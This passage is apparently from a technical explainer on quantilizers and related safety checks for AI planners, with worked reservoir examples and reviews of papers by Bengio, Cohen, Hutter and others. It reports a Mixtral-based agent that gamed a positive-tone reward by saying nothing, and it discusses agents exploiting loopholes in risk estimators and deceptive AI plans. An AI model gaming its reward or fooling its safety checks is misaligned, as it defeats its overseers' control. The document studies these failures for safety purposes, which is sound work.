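| Ranking by | True utility, normal errors | True utility, rare large errors |
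|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.4 | 0 |
| Average of three models | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Lowest of three models | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Averaging the models' scores is slightly better when errors are small and spread over all plans, but taking the lowest score is much better when errors are rare and large. Neither helps if the models share a flaw. For example, ten simulators built from the same code would all overrate the same twenty schedules if that code had no equation for riverbank collapse.

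### Rejecting plans that fail a safety check

A safety check changes the base distribution. Let p be the share of γ's probability on plans that the check accepts. Discarding the rest makes each accepted plan 1/p times as likely, and quantilizing can then make it up to 1/q times as likely again. The bound becomes:

expected cost ≤ E_γ[c, counted only on accepted plans]/(p × q)

The check tightens the bound if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the probability. The table shows the formula's results for the reservoir at q = 0.1.

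| Check | Schedules accepted | Harmful schedules accepted | Bound on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Catches most collapses | 9,000 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Rejects half of the schedules at random | 5,000 | 10 (on average) | 2 |
| Rejects half, but none of the harmful ones | 5,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Rejects 90%, but none of the harmful ones | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

The last two checks might test only for flooding and miss any effects on the banks. In that case, with the faulty simulator's ranking, the expected cost actually rises to 4 and 20. A stricter check is more dangerous here because the harmful schedules make up a larger share of those that remain.

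Designers can avoid this by raising q as they add checks, so that p × q stays constant. If a check accepts half of the schedules, they can draw from the top fifth of those instead of the top tenth. They still draw from 1,000 schedules, so the bound is at most 2 even if the check catches none of the 20 harmful ones. If it catches 15, the bound falls to 0.5.

The timing of the check also matters. Suppose the planner ranks the schedules, then draws from the top tenth until the check accepts one. If the check accepts only the twenty harmful schedules in that top tenth, the planner always chooses one of them, at a cost of 100. If an operator takes over after a rejected draw instead, the chance of each harmful schedule stays within the original cap. The designers then only have to add the operator's own expected cost to the original bound.

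Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a safety check that accounts for uncertainty about the world model. The check estimates an action's risk under different theories of the world and allows the action only if the highest estimate is acceptable. If one of the theories is correct, the true risk is no higher than that estimate. The check considers only theories that are plausible given the data, so that far-fetched ones don't block every action.

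The check ranks theories by their probability given the data. It counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest chance of harm predicted by any plausible theory is never below the true chance.

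Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The machine exploded if a payout exceeded a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. The check used 1,024 possible payout rules, all equally likely at the start, one of which was true. A 95% guarantee therefore requires an α below about 0.00005.

With a very small α, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. Values in between gave results similar to those of a simpler check that averaged the predicted harm over all the theories. The guarantee therefore greatly reduced what the agent earned, even in a small problem where the true theory was certain to be on the list.

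Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in a neural network that estimates the risk. A quantilizer limits the damage from such loopholes. If a check accepts 99% of draws from γ but misses 1% of the expected harm, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most about a tenth of γ's expected cost without the check. A maximizer could always choose a harmful plan that the check missed.

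### Raising q

Raising q protects against every kind of model error, including errors that no test has found. Moving from q = 0.01 to q = 0.1 cuts the bound on expected cost to a tenth. If the scores are normally distributed, the same change also cuts the chosen plan's average score advantage over a random draw from γ by about a third.

The loss is larger if only a tiny share of plans under γ succeed, because the cap also limits how often the quantilizer can pick one of them. Raising q doesn't remove the need to know the model's accuracy, since the rule for choosing the best q depends on η.

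Huang and colleagues tested a method with a similar limit on how far selection can move from the base model. It uses the rule for a known average squared error, in which a response's boost grows with its score. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n increased. With the limit, drawing more responses didn't reduce accuracy, because beyond a certain point it no longer pushed selection toward higher scores. A quantilizer with a fixed q has the same advantage.

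### Planning for the worst case instead

An agent could also choose plans by worst-case score alone, always taking the one that scores best. Cohen and Hutter (2020) analyse such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It assigns a probability to each possible world model and updates these probabilities as it learns. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then follows the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. It sometimes hands the decision to a mentor, such as a human, and is more likely to do so if the mentor might earn much more reward than the agent would.

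Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before, even if the designers never thought of that event. The proof has four steps:

1. Take the true world model and change it so that all rewards are zero after the event.
2. Until the event happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no data can count against the altered one.
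3. If β is high enough, the altered model is therefore always among those the agent considers.
4. Any policy that causes the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the altered model's initial probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β must be at least 99.99995% to keep this limit at or below 5%. Cohen and Hutter note that letting a mentor act for a period before the agent takes over can raise w.

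Despite its caution, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's in the long run, and the chance that it consults the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to take the larger reward more than half the time. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the agent may take to match the mentor, and the agent would need an impractical amount of computation in any complex environment.

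The theorem assumes that the set of models includes the true world and the altered versions used in the proof. Cohen and Hutter meet this condition by including every model that a computer could run within given limits on time and memory. A real designer might have only five simulators, which might not meet it.

Suppose none of the five simulators includes riverbank collapse. The worst-case planner may then choose one of the twenty harmful schedules, at a cost of 100, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer using the same scores has an expected cost of at most 2. Now suppose one simulator is right about everything, but half of the operators' own schedules cause a collapse. The base cost is then 50, so the quantilizer's bound is 500, which is uninformative because a collapse costs only 100. The worst-case planner avoids the harmful schedules as long as some harmless schedule does well in all five simulators.

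The true world only needs to be near the set, but being near it on average isn't enough. If one simulator overrates no schedule by more than 1, the worst-case planner's true utility is at most 1 below its worst-case score. If that simulator overrates schedules by 1 on average under γ, the planner might pick a single schedule that it overrates by 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer using the same scores would lose at most 10 in expectation from the overrating.

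Designers can combine the two methods by having a quantilizer rank plans by their worst-case scores. The cost bound then holds however bad the simulators are. If one simulator is right, the quantilizer's true utility is at least the average worst-case score in the top fraction. In exchange, designers give up the difference between that average and the best worst-case score.

Later work uses data in place of the assumption about the set. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, build a set of possible outcomes that contains the real one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method works with any predictor if new cases come from the same distribution as the data. They prove that someone who wants the highest utility they can count on with that probability should take the action with the best worst case over such a set.

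The method suits problems such as medical diagnosis, where the choice of treatment doesn't change which disease the patient has. At the reservoir, it could produce a range for the season's rainfall. But it assumes a known utility for each combination of action and outcome, so it wouldn't correct a formula that omits riverbanks. It also sets no limit on the loss in the remaining 5% of cases.

### When the base distribution is an imitation

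Quantilization needs a safe base distribution, and a learned imitation of safe people may not be one. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of what people have done so far. In a new situation, it assigns some probability to people starting to do something they have never done. It assigns more probability to behaviour that is simple to describe, such as "from now on, maximize the reward".

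Cohen and colleagues prove that after an unprecedented event, some policy earns almost the maximum predicted reward while having a small KL divergence from the imitator. The upper bound on that divergence depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the goal, not directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

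A probability cap has the same weakness. Suppose an imitator assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to a policy that no operator would follow, and the world model ranks that policy first. A 0.01-quantilizer then follows it 10% of the time. This is within the cap of 100 times the imitator's probability, but it exceeds any multiple of the operators' probability, which is zero.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The researchers capped its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation at 10 in some runs and 20 in others. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. In comparisons judged by another language model, the original Mixtral's teaching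 won 85% of the time against agents with a cap of 10 and 89% against those with a cap of 20.

Those limits are loose for a quantilizer, which can reach a KL divergence of 10 only if q is about one in 22,000 or less. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would include a teacher who kept silent like this, so the imitator probably made the behaviour more likely than it is among people.

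They propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the operators assigns to it. Suppose the operators make a fast release 10% of the time and a slow one 90% under one model, and 2% and 98% under another. The imitator gives the fast release 2% and the slow one 90%, and asks a human for help in the remaining 8% of cases.

If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the operators do. A quantilizer that uses it as a base distribution therefore satisfies:

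Q(a) ≤ (imitator's probability of a)/q ≤ γ(a)/q

This restores the cap relative to the real operators, but it again assumes that the truth is in the set, this time about how the operators behave instead of how the river does. The chance that the imitator asks for help falls to zero over time, but nobody yet knows how to build one at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with a group of separately trained models, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible.

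Even perfect imitation doesn't help if the people being imitated exploit the score. A discussion of *When to use quantilization* includes the example of a school that hires at random from the teachers whose pupils do best in tests. This works if there is a limit on how much teachers inflate test results on average. If every teacher coaches pupils for the test as hard as possible, there may be no useful limit to multiply by 1/q.

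### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few choices?

One objection is that a q-quantilizer is equivalent to an ordinary optimizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. In a long numbered list of plans drawn at random from γ, about one in every 1/q plans is in the top fraction q. An optimizer can therefore find one within the first few multiples of 1/q and identify it by its number, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits for q = 0.01.

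Suppose that under γ, any plan that takes n bits to describe has a probability of about 1/2ⁿ. A quantilizer whose q is slightly below 1/2ⁿ does at least as well as the best n-bit plan. So anyone who doubts that limiting an AI system's output makes it safe should also doubt quantilization.

The equivalence holds for the amount of selection, but it ignores what the agent selects from. Suppose people steer a robot by joystick and make coffee in half of their attempts. A 0.25-quantilizer with a good ranking always makes coffee, using two bits of selection among actions people actually took. If γ instead consisted of random motor commands, almost none of which make coffee, q would have to be tiny before the robot made any.

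The reverse argument depends on a base distribution that favours short descriptions. A program that seizes control of a computer might be short, but human operators might write it far less often than its length suggests. Cohen and colleagues' result is a reason to take the objection more seriously when γ is a learned imitation, because their ideal imitator favours simple behaviour.

The optimizer in the comparison also has to use a new random list each time, because with a fixed list it may choose the same harmful plan every time. The objection is strongest when q is very small. At q = 10⁻⁴², as in the brick-tower example, the agent has about 140 bits of choice, and the cap offers no practical protection.

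### Are the gains worth the cost?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about quantilizers built from models such as GPT, criticizes them for gaining little from a lot of computation. They gain log₂(1/q) bits of selection, but the computation grows in proportion to 1/q because the agent has to draw about that many plans to find a good one. The limit on added danger grows at the same rate as the computation.

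| q | Bits of selection | Average score above the mean, in standard deviations | Limit on expected cost, as a multiple of the base cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 3.37 | 1,000 |

The complaint is fair for the scores in the table, which follow a normal distribution. Going from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 raises the score by 0.7 standard deviations but multiplies both the computation required and the limit on harm by ten. According to the post, a larger model with more training might be a better use of the computing power.

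But the gain can also grow in proportion to 1/q. If 5% of a model's attempts at a task succeed and a reliable test identifies the successes, a 0.05-quantilizer succeeds every time, which is a twentyfold improvement from 4.3 bits of selection.

Another option in the post is to ask the model to write as an unusually capable person, which improves the plans without lowering q. This works like filtering the base distribution, so if such people wrote one in 50 of the model's original plans, the request can make a harmful plan up to 50 times as likely. Quantilizing then multiplies that probability by up to 1/q. According to the post, lowering q also makes the agent more likely to pick a plan whose imagined author isn't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist.

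A commenter on the post argues that quantilizers were never meant to make such a model safer. In the commenter's view, they are meant to be safer than agents that don't draw from a trusted distribution at all, when that distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection. The commenter worries more about unsafe training data than about the 1/q factor.

To reduce the computation each plan needs, the commenter suggests training a second model on the selected plans, so that later plans take one draw each. But the second model, like Carey's networks, would only approximate a quantilizer.
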